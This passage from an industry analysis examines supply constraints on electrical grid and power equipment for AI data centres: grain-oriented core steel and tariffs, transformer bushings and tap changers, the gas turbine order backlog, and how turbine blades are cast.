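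Standardisation has limits because grids use different voltages, and a utility often has to match a new transformer to existing equipment. Kaufmann can standardise more easily because it builds new substations for similar projects. Even a standard transformer needs winding, drying and testing, so a factory whose ovens are already full would gain little. But a company that builds many similar data centres, each with its own new substation, could order the same transformer dozens of times. It would be much better placed than an old utility to get more transformers from existing factories.

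## The few suppliers of transformer steel and parts

Even a transformer factory with enough ovens and trained winders needs core steel, bushings and usually tap changers, and few companies make any of these. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of grain-oriented electrical steel, the steel used in the cores. Most transformers installed in the United States probably contain foreign steel, so having only one domestic producer has so far affected prices more than the number of transformers. Shortages of bushings and tap changers may be harder to work around, because the same few makers supply transformer factories worldwide.

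### How mills make grain-oriented steel

The current in a transformer reverses 100 or 120 times a second, depending on the country's grid, and the magnetism in the core reverses with it. Each reversal wastes a little energy as heat. Iron crystals are built from cubes of atoms and magnetise most easily along the edges of those cubes. Steelmakers reduce the loss by growing crystals that nearly all have one of these edges along the length of the sheet. Core makers then stack the sheets so that the magnetic field runs along that length.

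The mill starts with very clean steel that contains about 3% silicon. The silicon raises the steel's electrical resistance, which weakens the stray currents that the changing magnetic field sets up in the metal. Much more silicon would make the steel brittle enough to crack during cold rolling. The mill also adds traces of other elements, such as manganese and sulphur, which later form tiny particles.

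In the traditional process, a furnace heats each slab to as much as 1,400°C to dissolve these elements. Workers roll the hot slab to about 2 millimetres, anneal it (soften it with controlled heating) and then roll it cold to between 0.2 and 0.3 millimetres. Some grades need a second round of annealing and cold rolling. Another anneal in damp hydrogen removes the carbon and lets a fresh set of small crystals form.

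In the most important step, which takes several days, workers coat the strip with magnesium oxide, wind it into coils and heat the coils to about 1,200°C in hydrogen. The tiny particles keep most crystals from growing, but crystals that point in the right direction grow and replace their neighbours, until some are more than a centimetre across. The hydrogen then removes the leftover sulphur, and the magnesium oxide turns into a glassy film. Finally, the mill flattens the strip and adds an insulating coating to stop currents passing between sheets.

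An ordinary steel mill lacks the special annealing lines, coil furnaces and coating equipment needed to make grain-oriented steel. Its staff also lack experience, and a small error in the slab can spoil the crystal growth weeks later. In June 2021, US Steel announced a $450 million line at its Big River plant in Arkansas to make 200,000 tons a year of non-oriented electrical steel, according to Fastmarkets' *USS to build NGO line at Big River Steel*. This steel is easier to make, has similar magnetic properties in every direction and mostly goes into motors and generators. The line opened 28 months later, in October 2023, as Schollaert (2023) reported in *U.S. Steel Opens New NGO Electrical Steel Line at BRS*. A line for grain-oriented steel would probably take longer. Big River Steel (2023) also said that there are few producers because few companies will take the risk for a niche market.

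### One American producer

Cleveland-Cliffs makes its grain-oriented steel at Butler, Pennsylvania, and Zanesville, Ohio. It has no American competitor because the other producer, Allegheny Technologies, left the business in 2016. American factories that make cores for the smaller distribution transformers get 95% of their steel from Cleveland-Cliffs, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026).

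That figure makes the country look more dependent on the company than it is. According to the same report, 25% to 30% of distribution transformers are imported finished, and American factories import between half and three-quarters of the cores for the rest. If the imported cores contain no Cleveland-Cliffs steel, the company's steel is in only 17% to 36% of the distribution transformers that Americans buy. The share could be lower, since *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025) puts finished imports at half of supply. About 80% of large power transformers are imported, so the company's steel is unlikely to be in more than about a fifth of them.

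Cleveland-Cliffs is expanding slowly. In August 2024 the government awarded it the first $19 million of up to $75 million for four electric induction furnaces at Butler, which will heat slabs for the high-temperature stage. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Industrial Demonstrations Program* (2024) presented the project mainly as a way to reduce emissions, because the new furnaces will replace two that burn natural gas, but by October 2026 the government was emphasising output. According to WPXI's *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material* (2026), more precise heating should let the mill make 25% more steel in the same space, and Cleveland-Cliffs is contributing $200 million. WPXI says the project will be completed in 2028, but Cleveland-Cliffs' project page, *Steel Slab Electrified Induction Reheat Furnace Upgrade*, gives 2029.

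Even on the earlier date, 25% growth over about four years is less than 6% a year, and at that rate output would take about 12 years to double. American demand for power transformers more than doubled in the six years to 2025.

US Steel confirmed in November 2025 that it would build a grain-oriented steel plant at Big River in Arkansas, which would make it the second American producer, but it gave no capacity or opening date at the time, according to Argus' *US Steel to invest in new electrical steel facility* (2025). If construction took as long as it did for the non-oriented line, the plant would open in spring 2028 at the earliest. US Steel's owner, Nippon Steel, already makes grain-oriented steel in Japan and can help the Arkansas staff with the process.

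Existing equipment could supply some extra steel sooner. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers have told the Department of Energy that they switched part of their grain-oriented capacity to steel for electric vehicles. They could switch it back if transformer makers paid enough.

### Imports and tariffs

China is the world's largest producer of grain-oriented steel. Mills in Japan, South Korea, Russia and the European Union also make it. South Korea supplied 85% of American imports in 2020. Since 2018, the price of foreign steel in the United States has depended heavily on tariffs. The tariff changes in the table below come from the Congressional Research Service up to 2025 and from the National Law Review for 2026.

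| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March 2018 | 25% on electrical steel from most countries, but not on finished cores |
| February 2025 | exemptions end for Canada, Mexico, South Korea and others |
| June 2025 | steel rate rises to 50% |
| August 2025 | 50% rate extends to the steel in imported cores and laminations (cut sheets) |
| April 2026 | 50% on goods made almost entirely of metal, 25% on goods made largely of it, 15% on some grid equipment through 2027 |

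Transformer makers had to pay the 2018 tariff on imported steel but not on imported finished cores, so core imports rose from $29 million in 2016 to $205 million in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. About 95% of the 2019 total came from Canada and Mexico. The increase shows that core making, which is mostly cutting and stacking sheets, can move or expand far faster than steelmaking, although imports started low and some of the new ones replaced American production. Monthly imports were above $40 million in 2025, compared with $10 million in 2018, according to Cuthrell.

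The tariffs add a fairly small amount to the cost of a large transformer. If foreign steel costs $3,000 a tonne and the core needs 100 tonnes, the steel costs $300,000 and a 50% tariff adds $150,000. A large transformer costs several million dollars, so the tariff would raise its price by a few per cent. A data centre company that wants its transformer a year earlier would surely pay that. But a small American core factory may not be able to afford the tariff if its foreign competitors buy steel without it.

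The temporary 15% rate rises to 25% on 1 January 2028, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*. With lead times of more than two years, a utility that orders covered equipment from abroad today can't be sure which rate it will pay.

### Amorphous cores and the efficiency rule

Another way around the shortage is to make cores from amorphous metal. Manufacturers pour a thin stream of molten iron, boron and silicon onto a cold, fast-spinning wheel. The metal freezes in about a thousandth of a second, too quickly for crystals to form, and comes off as a ribbon roughly a tenth as thick as ordinary core steel. Without crystals, its magnetism reverses more easily, so the core wastes much less energy while the transformer is idling. But amorphous metal can carry less magnetism than grain-oriented steel, so the core has to be bigger. The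 ribbon is also narrow and brittle, so it suits small transformers better than the largest ones.

In January 2023 the Department of Energy proposed efficiency standards for distribution transformers that would have pushed nearly 95% of them to amorphous cores, according to Schwartz. Manufacturers can't convert a production line for grain-oriented steel cores to amorphous metal, so they would have needed new lines and new designs for thousands of models. That June, 47 senators asked the department not to worsen the transformer shortage. Cleveland-Cliffs, which stood to lose most of this market, campaigned against the proposal with the United Auto Workers.

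The final rule of April 2024 was much milder than the proposal. It lets about 75% of distribution transformers keep grain-oriented cores and gives manufacturers until 2029 to comply. About 95% of American transformer cores used grain-oriented steel in 2023. If the other 5% were amorphous, the proposal would have required 19 times as many amorphous cores, while the final rule requires five times as many. A fivefold increase in five years still means doubling about every two years, which is close to AI timescales, though imports can supply part of the increase.

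The original proposal might have helped buyers of large transformers in the long run by freeing most of the grain-oriented steel that distribution transformers use. But makers of distribution transformers would then have depended on amorphous metal, which also has few suppliers. The Congressional Research Service names only one American plant that makes it, in South Carolina, owned by the Japanese-owned company Metglas. To meet the rule quickly, manufacturers would have had to import amorphous metal, as they now import cores. Hitachi Energy already imports it from China for its factory in Quebec.

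The rule may change again. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) asked whether the standards harm national security and supply. *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns* (Walton, 2026) reports that utility associations, which had supported the final rule, oppose its repeal. The uncertainty probably does some harm, since a company that builds an amorphous line now could lose much of its market before 2029.

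### Bushings and tap changers

A bushing carries a live conductor through the wall of a transformer's earthed steel tank. At several hundred thousand volts, electricity would jump from the conductor to the edge of the hole if only air separated them. High-voltage bushings therefore surround the conductor with many layers of insulation and thin metal foil, which spread the voltage evenly from the centre to the outside. An air bubble or a crease between the layers can eventually make the bushing fail, sometimes with an explosion that destroys the transformer.

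A tap changer adjusts a transformer's voltage by changing how many turns of a coil are in use:

output voltage = input voltage × output turns ÷ input turns

If the input voltage falls by 5%, switching from 1,000 input turns to 950 brings the output back to its old level. An on-load tap changer does this while the transformer is running. It briefly joins the old and new connections through resistors, then completes the switch, all in a fraction of a second. Breaking the old connection first would cause a powerful arc, and joining the two directly would short-circuit part of the coil. The tap changer has to repeat the switch reliably many thousands of times.

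Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, an article for a trade fair, names bushings and on-load tap changers as the parts that most often delay a transformer. Both need certification for each application, so a transformer factory can't easily switch suppliers. Few companies make either part. The leading makers of tap changers are Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen in Germany, Hitachi Energy and the Chinese company Huaming. Hitachi Energy also makes bushings, as does Trench, a German group.

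The waits for transformer parts may be less harmful at present than they sound. Bushings recently took two years to arrive, while the average American lead time for a power transformer was 128 weeks. A factory that orders bushings as soon as it receives a transformer order would have about 24 weeks to spare. But if new factories cut the transformer queue to a year, finished tanks would sit idle until their bushings arrived, so transformer makers can't get lead times much below two years unless their suppliers expand too.

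Trench's annual revenue has doubled since April 2024 to more than €1 billion, according to GE Vernova (2026), which agreed in October 2026 to buy the company for $9 billion. Higher prices probably account for some of that growth, but it is still much faster than any growth the transformer makers plan. GE Vernova expects Trench's revenue to reach $1.9 billion in 2028. Trench's backlog and framework agreements total about $5 billion, or roughly four and a half years of current revenue. The queue is shorter than that because the framework agreements run into the next decade and include work that customers have not yet ordered.

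The sale should close in late 2027. It will change who controls the supply of parts but won't add a factory. Trench is separately preparing a new site in North Carolina to make equipment for 765-kilovolt lines, starting the same year. GE Vernova already buys from Trench, and other transformer makers that buy from Trench would depend on a competitor for parts. This would not necessarily cut them off, since Hitachi Energy has long sold components to its rivals. But in a severe shortage, GE Vernova would have an obvious reason to supply its own factories first.

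### When a single national source is a real limit

Imports can replace a missing national supplier as long as foreign mills have steel to sell and the government lets it in. The evidence on whether foreign mills have enough is mixed. Manufacturers surveyed in 2024 considered core steel their greatest materials risk, and Banovic thinks they were right, because thyssenkrupp, a big German producer, has since cut its output in response to rising costs. But a mill does not usually cut output when its product is scarce worldwide. Asian factories also deliver large transformers in about 12 months, according to Fayyaz, which would be difficult if core steel were scarce everywhere. The world seems to have enough core steel for now, at least for buyers who can use Asian suppliers.

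The second condition looks less secure. An executive order restricts foreign equipment for the high-voltage grid if it poses a security risk, and the detailed rules are due around 24 December 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Strict rules could exclude some of the suppliers with the shortest queues. If that happened, or if a war stopped shipping, output at Butler would largely determine how many transformer cores the United States could make.

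A long breakdown at Butler would disrupt American core factories even if they could import steel freely. They would all need foreign steel at once, and would have to find mills with spare capacity and test the new steel in their designs. Keeping months of stock would help, but few companies like to pay for it. A second producer in Arkansas would therefore be valuable even if it added little to the world's supply.

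The US government can also pay directly for a more secure supply. In April 2026 the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) declared transformers and core steel essential to national defence and authorised the Department of Energy to make purchase commitments. A commitment to buy a new mill's output for ten years would remove much of the risk that keeps companies out of this niche market. A declaration alone achieves little, however. President Biden issued a similar one for transformers in 2022, and Congress provided $500 million under the same law, but the Congressional Research Service found no evidence that any of it went to transformers or other grid components.

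## Heavy gas turbines and the backlog of 2024 to 2026

A buyer who reserved a gas turbine from GE Vernova in the summer of 2026 could expect to receive it in 2031. The company had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract, almost six years of production at the rate it hoped to reach that autumn. Turbine makers expanded much faster around 2000, but that boom ended badly and they have been cautious about expanding since. Part of today's wait is therefore due to their choice to limit expansion. GE Vernova has raised its production target twice since October 2025.

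### The machine and its makers

The compressor and the turbine share one rotor. Workers build it by bolting together heavy forged discs and slotting blades into grooves around the rims. They spin the finished rotor to check its balance, since even a small imbalance would damage the machine at full speed. A crane then lowers the rotor into the bottom half of a steel casing, and workers bolt on the top half and fit the burners.

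A turbine factory buys its largest forgings from plants such as Muroran and many of the blades that run hottest from specialist foundries, so it needs large machine tools, strong cranes and test equipment, but no giant press. That makes it easier to enlarge than a heavy forge, though it can't deliver more turbines than its suppliers can provide parts for.

The largest gas turbines each produce more than 500 megawatts. Most big stations also use the hot exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. This arrangement, called combined cycle, produces roughly 50% more power from the same fuel. The best of these stations convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

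Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Mark Nelson, who runs the consultancy Radiant Energy Group, told Fortune that "only a few companies on Earth can make the highest efficiency turbines". High efficiency requires very hot gas, and banks and insurers don't trust a new design until it has been through years of testing and service.

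### The boom around 2000

In the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent companies such as Calpine rushed to build gas-fired stations. Gas was cheap, and the stations were quick to build. Developers ordered turbines in bulk, sometimes before they had sites for them, and could sell each other their places in a factory's queue.

American companies added roughly 10 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 1999 and 57 gigawatts in 2002. Annual additions grew almost sixfold in three years, doubling about every 14 months, which is within the AI timescales defined earlier.

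Turbine factories grew somewhat more slowly than the American figures, which include the steam turbines in combined-cycle stations. Manufacturers probably also sent some machines to the United States that they would otherwise have sold elsewhere, and they had spare capacity when the boom began. Even so, no transformer maker or forge in the earlier sections increased deliveries to a large market nearly as fast.

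The new stations soon produced more electricity than the market needed, and prices fell. The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and banks became much less willing to lend to independent power companies. Developers cancelled turbine orders, paid termination fees and put some finished machines into storage. NRG Energy and Mirant, two of the biggest independent producers, filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. By then annual additions of gas-fired capacity had fallen below 20 gigawatts.

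Manufacturers were disappointed again in the 2010s. Siemens closed its turbine factory in Hamilton, Ontario, in 2011 and moved the work to North Carolina. General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, bought the power business of the French company Alstom in 2015, shortly before demand for large turbines fell. In November 2017 Siemens announced about 6,900 job cuts. It estimated that the world would buy around 110 large turbines a year, while factories could make around 400. General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business the following month, and in 2018 it wrote off about $22 billion, mostly because of the Alstom purchase.

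Siemens estimated that factories could make 400 turbines a year in 2017, which would have come to 120 gigawatts if each turbine averaged 300 megawatts. GE Vernova, by comparison, aims for 30 gigawatts in 2030. Siemens had a reason to emphasise overcapacity while it was cutting jobs, and its estimate doesn't show that suppliers could have provided blades and shafts for all 400 turbines. But the estimate suggests that the industry is short of capacity today largely because companies gave it up when demand was low. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) likewise says the industry spent much of the past decade managing overcapacity.

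These companies' executives have therefore seen large order books disappear. Termination fees compensated the makers for some of the cancelled orders after 2001 but did not replace the factories' lost work.

### Order books in 2026

GE Vernova reports firm orders and slot reservations together. The table uses the company's figures, except for the first row, which comes from Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025).

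| Date | Orders and reservations (gigawatts) |
| --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 50 |
| End of June 2025 | 55 |
| End of September 2025 | 62 |
| End of December 2025 | 83 |
| End of March 2026 | 100 |
| End of June 2026 | 116 |
| End of December 2026 (forecast) | at least 130 |

The total more than doubled in the year to June 2026, reaching 116 gigawatts. Only 53 gigawatts were firm orders, and the other 63 were reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. Customers converted 10 gigawatts of reservations into orders in the second quarter. Reservations are still easier to abandon than orders, and developers abandoned even orders after 2001.

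Demand slowed in the third quarter of 2026. GE Vernova signed 40 gigawatts of orders and reservations in the first half of the year, an average of 20 per quarter. The total had reached 52 gigawatts by the end of September, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report based on an article in the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. The third quarter therefore added only 12 gigawatts. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, also reported that turbine orders were slowing.

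The slowdown doesn't look like the start of a collapse. At 12 gigawatts a quarter, GE Vernova is signing orders at a rate of 48 gigawatts a year, more than twice what it can build, so the queue is still growing. Before the quarter ended, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that the company's forecast of 20 gigawatts for the second half of the year was "likely to prove to be conservative" (Prior, 2026, Foreign Policy Journal). In October the company raised its forecast for the year-end total from 125 to at least 130 gigawatts. If it ships about 5 gigawatts a quarter, it needs to sign roughly another 12 in the last three months to reach 130, so orders would hold steady.

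The company's orders across all its businesses rose 96% from a year earlier to $29.3 billion in the third quarter, according to the German market report *GE Vernova* (2026). Total orders can rise while turbine signings fall, because the company also sells grid equipment and counts a reserved turbine as an order only when the customer signs the firm contract.

The other two makers have smaller order books. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that Siemens Energy had booked 15 gigawatts of turbines in a single quarter, bringing its backlog to 69 gigawatts, and that Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of large turbines on order. Adding GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts brings the total to 220, more than four times what American buyers ordered in 2025. This total is approximate because GE Vernova's figure includes reservations and Mitsubishi's excludes smaller machines.

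Strazik says the industry is in "the early stages of this electricity investment super cycle", and told analysts that talks with customers already covered deliveries in 2032 and beyond. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Developers in 2000 were just as confident, and some of today's customers may also have reserved more turbines than they will use. But demand now comes from more kinds of customer. The earlier boom depended heavily on independent producers in one country, whereas Strazik mentioned talks in Brazil, Qatar, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico as well as the United States.

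### Prices and the share going to data centres

Turbine prices have risen quickly. GE Vernova's orders for gas equipment cost over 20% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, according to ServerNews, and the company expects its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be almost 50% higher than for 2025.

Part of the increase may come from a change in what customers buy. Smaller turbines cost more per kilowatt, and GE Vernova told analysts in October 2025 that recent orders had shifted towards small and aeroderivative models, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a summary and transcript of the call. In the second quarter of 2026, customers ordered 61 aeroderivative turbines and 52 heavy-duty ones, only 15 of them from the HA class, the company's largest and most efficient family. Prices per kilowatt are also hard to compare between quarters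 because a complete combined-cycle order includes more equipment than an order for the gas turbine alone.

Scarcity probably explains most of the rest. GE Vernova told analysts on the same call that its reservations carried higher prices and better margins than its existing orders. As those reservations become firm orders and then deliveries, its profits should keep rising for several years, even if new customers stop accepting higher prices.

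The share of turbines going to data centres is less clear than the news coverage suggests. In May 2025 Eric Gray, who runs GE Vernova's gas power business, told Axios that data centres were "probably one of the smaller slivers of what's actually driving the market today". About a third of the company's 21 gigawatts of reservations were then connected with data centres. If none of the firm orders were for data centres, their share of the total order book was about 7 gigawatts, or 14%.

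By the autumn of 2026 the company had about 100 customers for gas equipment in 25 countries, and a fifth of them were data centre operators, according to ServerNews. Because this is a share of customers, it would understate data centres' share of the gigawatts ordered if they place larger orders than other customers do. It also leaves out utilities that buy turbines to supply data centres through the grid. ServerNews describes data centres as the main reason for the growth in orders, which could be true even if they account for less than half of the order book.

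If data centres do hold a minority of the places in the queue, they could get more turbines by outbidding other customers, as they could with transformers. Because GE Vernova has sold most of its production up to 2031, they would have to do this partly by buying places from companies that already hold them, as developers did around 2000.

### How the production plans have grown

GE Vernova has repeatedly underestimated demand. In October 2025 Strazik expected orders and reservations to approach 70 gigawatts by December, according to Utility Dive, but they reached 83. In December 2025 the company announced that it expected its total backlog, including services and grid equipment, to reach about $200 billion by the end of 2028. The backlog was already $197 billion by October 2026, although some of the increase came from acquiring the transformer maker Prolec GE.

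Its production plans followed demand upwards:

| Date of plan | Target (gigawatts a year) |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 24 by 2028 |
| July 2026 | 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 |

In October 2025, GE Vernova was still hiring and installing machines to reach 20 gigawatts a year and had not announced a higher target. In December it decided on 24 gigawatts, with the new capacity split between its factories in France and South Carolina, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. By July 2026, it was "implementing actions to produce 30 GW in 2030" (GE Vernova, 2026).

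GE Vernova is expanding production inside its existing factories. By the middle of 2026 it had installed about 325 new machines and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. Strazik has said that much of the capacity needed to reach 30 gigawatts will also fit inside the present sites. This avoids most of the planning and construction that a new factory requires, but the company still has to wait for machine tools and train people to use them.

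Output that grows from 20 gigawatts in late 2026 to 30 in 2030 rises about 11% a year, and at that rate it doubles in just under seven years. Siemens Energy had a similar plan in late 2025, to grow from roughly 20 gigawatts a year to roughly 30 by about the end of the decade.

Mitsubishi is expanding faster. It first planned to raise turbine capacity by 30%, but its chief executive, Eisaku Ito, said in 2025 that this was not enough and that the company would double capacity over two years. If it succeeds, its expansion will be about as fast as the Muroran forge's between 2008 and 2011. Mitsubishi started from a smaller output than GE Vernova, so it will add fewer gigawatts than GE Vernova would with the same percentage increase.

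Luckow's estimate that manufacturers' plans would raise world production capacity by roughly 30% by 2030 now looks low. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy each plan to expand by about half from recent levels, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity, but only Mitsubishi's plan comes close to matching the pace of AI.

The expansion plans may also be difficult to carry out. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of turbines in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 12 gigawatts. Its signings and order totals imply that it shipped about 7 gigawatts in the whole first half. Deliveries vary from quarter to quarter, and the target of 20 gigawatts a year applied only from the third quarter. But to reach that rate, which is the starting point of its expansion, the company would have to build turbines about 40% faster than it did in the first half.

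### How long the backlog would take to clear

By the queue formula, GE Vernova would need roughly 5.8 years (116 ÷ 20) to build the 116 gigawatts under contract at the end of June 2026, if it built 20 gigawatts a year and took no new orders. It would finish in the spring of 2032.

If output rises as planned, GE Vernova will build 10 gigawatts of turbines in the second half of 2026, 20 in 2027 and 24 in 2028. Assuming it builds another 24 in 2029 and 30 in 2030, it will have built 108 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and will finish the remaining 8 gigawatts of its backlog by about April 2031. This is consistent with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reported in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

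The table repeats the calculation for faster growth and for the 130 gigawatts that GE Vernova expects to have under contract at the end of 2026.

| Annual output | 116 gigawatts from July 2026 | 130 gigawatts from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 20 gigawatts | spring 2032 | mid-2033 |
| Follows the plan, with 24 gigawatts in 2029 | spring 2031 | early 2032 |
| Follows the plan, but reaches 30 gigawatts in 2029 | start of 2031 | late 2031 |
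| Doubles every two years from 2027 | late summer 2029 | early 2030 |
| Doubles every year from 2027 | autumn 2028 | early 2029 |

GE Vernova's plan would clear its backlog only about a year sooner than building 20 gigawatts a year, because most of the extra output comes late. Reaching 30 gigawatts a year early would also make little difference. Doubling output every year would save another two and a half years, but the company would have to build 40 gigawatts in 2027 and 80 in 2028, and would then need very many new orders to keep the factories open.

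Cancellations could shorten the queue more than all but the fastest of these expansions. If every reservation lapsed, the company could build the remaining 53 gigawatts of firm orders in a little over two and a half years at 20 gigawatts a year. That is an extreme case, but even if only a third lapsed, the queue would shrink by 21 gigawatts, or about a year's work.

The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that no new orders arrive. At the slower pace of the third quarter, customers sign contracts for 48 gigawatts a year while the company builds 20, so each year adds 28 gigawatts to the queue, or 1.4 years of work at the present production rate. The queue would still grow if the company built 30 gigawatts a year.

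### How much of the slowness is a choice

GE Vernova is short of factory capacity and could afford to expand faster, even though some of its cash is probably customers' advance payments, which it will need to spend on their turbines. It had $13.1 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, after returning $3.9 billion to shareholders in the first half of the year. In December 2025 it doubled its dividend and said it expected at least $22 billion of free cash flow from 2025 to 2028, after investing about $10 billion.

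This caution makes sense for the company. At 20 gigawatts a year, the June order book is almost six years of work. If the company doubled its capacity to 40 gigawatts a year, the same orders would last less than three years. Turbine factories can run for decades, so the company would then need 40 gigawatts of new orders every year to keep them busy. Over the past two decades, American customers ordered an average of less than 10 gigawatts a year from all manufacturers combined.

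A shortage is also profitable for the company. If the average price rises by 50% and output stays at 20 gigawatts, the company eventually earns as much revenue as it would from selling 30 gigawatts at the old price, without buying machine tools or hiring anyone. It then has much less reason to add capacity that might push prices down again.

The makers are expanding anyway, for two reasons. Each risks losing customers to the others, or to makers of smaller machines, if its queue gets too long. A turbine also brings in decades of maintenance work, so a company that delivers fewer turbines now will have less maintenance work later. Services account for $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion backlog. These pressures help explain why the company raised its target so soon after setting it, although the new targets are still far below demand.

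Mitsubishi's plan gives some idea of what is physically possible. If GE Vernova could also double its output every two years, it would clear the June order book in the late summer of 2029, about 20 months earlier than under its own plan. Those 20 months are a reasonable first estimate of how much of the wait is due to choice rather than physical limits. New machine tools take time to arrive, so it would be too late to change output much in 2027. But even if output stayed at 20 gigawatts that year, then rose to 40 in 2028 and 57 in 2029, the company would still clear the orders in the autumn of 2029.

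The estimate has weaknesses. Mitsubishi has announced a doubling but has not yet shown that it can deliver one, and a larger company may find it harder to double because it needs more parts and more trained people. The boom around 2000 suggests instead that the whole industry can grow at least this fast when makers believe in the demand. But turbine makers had spare capacity then. They would now have to rebuild some of what they closed, and many experienced workers have retired or changed jobs.

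If customers took over the risk of expanding production, turbine makers would have little financial reason to hold back. A reservation fee covers only one turbine, while a maker considering a new factory worries about demand in the ten or twenty years after current orders run out. A group of large technology companies could promise to buy a fixed amount every year, whether they needed it or not, or pay for the new machine tools directly, much as utilities' down payments helped to finance the Muroran expansion. They might find this cheaper than leaving data centres idle while they waited for electricity.

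Suppliers could still limit how fast turbine makers expand. Japan Steel Works plans to increase its shaft capacity by 50% by March 2029. That would be enough for GE Vernova's plan if GE Vernova keeps its share, but far too little for turbine makers that double their output every year or two, unless other forges expand as well. The foundries that cast blades and vanes for the hottest part of the turbine would have to expand at the same time, which would probably be harder for them than for the forges.

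## Turbine blades and vanes, and SpaceX's plan to cast its own

Elon Musk says the bottleneck in gas turbine production is a shortage of cast blades and vanes. Four companies make most of the Western supply, and they also serve aircraft engine makers. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which runs some of the world's largest AI data centres, is therefore setting up its own foundry in Bastrop, Texas. SpaceX can easily afford one, but casting these parts without defects is difficult, and the company probably won't have many usable blades before 2028.

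### Why the hottest blades are hard to make

In the newest turbines, the gas around the first blades is roughly 1,650 to 1,980°C, about 440°C above the melting point of the blades' metal, as the Chinese journalist 董 reports in *马斯克解决发电瓶颈！SpaceX要自产“燃气轮机叶片”*. The blades survive because compressor air flows through narrow channels inside them and leaves through small holes, covering the surface with a cooler film. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat.

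The spinning rotor also pulls each blade outward with a force thousands of times the blade's weight. Hot metal under this pull slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, and tends to crack along the boundaries between its crystals. An ordinary casting is equiaxed, with many small crystals pointing in all directions. In a directionally solidified blade, long crystals run from one end to the other, so few boundaries lie across the pull, and a single-crystal blade has none. Vanes don't spin, but the first row meets the hottest gas.

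### How a foundry casts a blade

Foundries make turbine blades and vanes by investment casting, which uses a wax copy of each part. SpaceX's *Production Manager, Blades and Vanes Foundry* (2026), a job advertisement, describes a single production line from ceramic cores to final inspection.

Workers first make a ceramic core, a thin, brittle piece in the shape of the blade's future cooling channels. They inject ceramic paste into a metal mould and fire the core in a kiln. They then place it in a second mould and inject wax around it to form the blade's outer shape. Both moulds have to be very accurate. If the core sits slightly off-centre, one wall of the blade comes out too thin. In its job posting *Sr. Tooling Design Engineer, Investment Casting*, SpaceX asks for someone who can design the moulds to "extremely tight tolerances".

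Next, workers dip the wax in liquid ceramic, cover it with ceramic grains and let it dry. They repeat this until they build up a strong shell, which takes days, mostly for drying. Pressurised steam melts out the wax, leaving a hollow shell with the core still fixed inside. A furnace then melts the nickel alloy in a vacuum, because ingredients such as aluminium would react with air, and pours it into the hot shell.

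For an equiaxed part, the metal can simply cool. For columnar and single-crystal parts, the shell stands on a water-cooled copper plate in a heated chamber, and the furnace slowly lowers it out of the heat. The metal freezes from the bottom up, and crystals that point upward outgrow the rest and form columns. To get a single crystal, the foundry adds a narrow spiral passage below the blade. Only one crystal gets through, and it grows to fill the blade. If the shell moves too fast or loses heat unevenly, stray crystals form and spoil the casting.

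Workers break off the shell and dissolve the core in a hot alkaline solution, which has to reach the end of every channel. Heat treatment evens out the alloy. Inspectors use X-rays to check the crystal's direction and look for leftover pieces of core, ultrasound to measure the walls, and dye to reveal cracks. Finally, workers cut the root, which holds the blade in the rotor, drill the cooling holes, and apply the metal and ceramic coatings.

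### Scrap and furnace time

Almost every step can ruin a part. Cores crack, shells leak, stray crystals appear, and pieces of core stay behind and block the cooling air. The foundry's yield, or the share of parts that turn out well, is the product of the shares that pass each step:

yield = share passing step 1 × share passing step 2 × … × share passing the last step

In a hypothetical six-step process, the overall yield is about 74% if 95% of parts pass each step, but only 38% if 85% do. A foundry that learned to raise its pass rate at each step from 85% to 95% would nearly double its output without buying another furnace.

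A fault also costs more the later workers find it. A cracked core costs little if they find it before the wax goes in, but a stray crystal usually stays hidden until they remove the shell, after the casting has used its furnace time.

Furnace time is often the hardest capacity to add. A foundry can dry more shells by enlarging the drying room, but each solidification furnace holds only a few large parts. If the shell moves at 3 millimetres a minute, a 10-centimetre aircraft blade solidifies in about half an hour, while a 40-centimetre power station blade takes more than two hours. If the furnace also holds only a quarter as many of the larger blades, each one uses 16 times as much furnace time. A foundry with orders for both kinds would want a much higher price for the large blade.

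### The four main suppliers

Howmet Aerospace and Berkshire Hathaway's Precision Castparts have the largest market shares, according to The Currency. The other two big Western suppliers are Consolidated Precision Products (CPP), owned by private-equity investors, and Britain's Doncasters, whose parent company recently listed in New York. The French engine maker Safran is building its own casting plant, and Siemens Energy is already expanding its casting capacity, according to TIKR's *Howmet Aerospace Stock Drops 8% As Elon Musk Announces In-House Turbine Production*. 董's claim that only four firms in the world have the technology is therefore too narrow.

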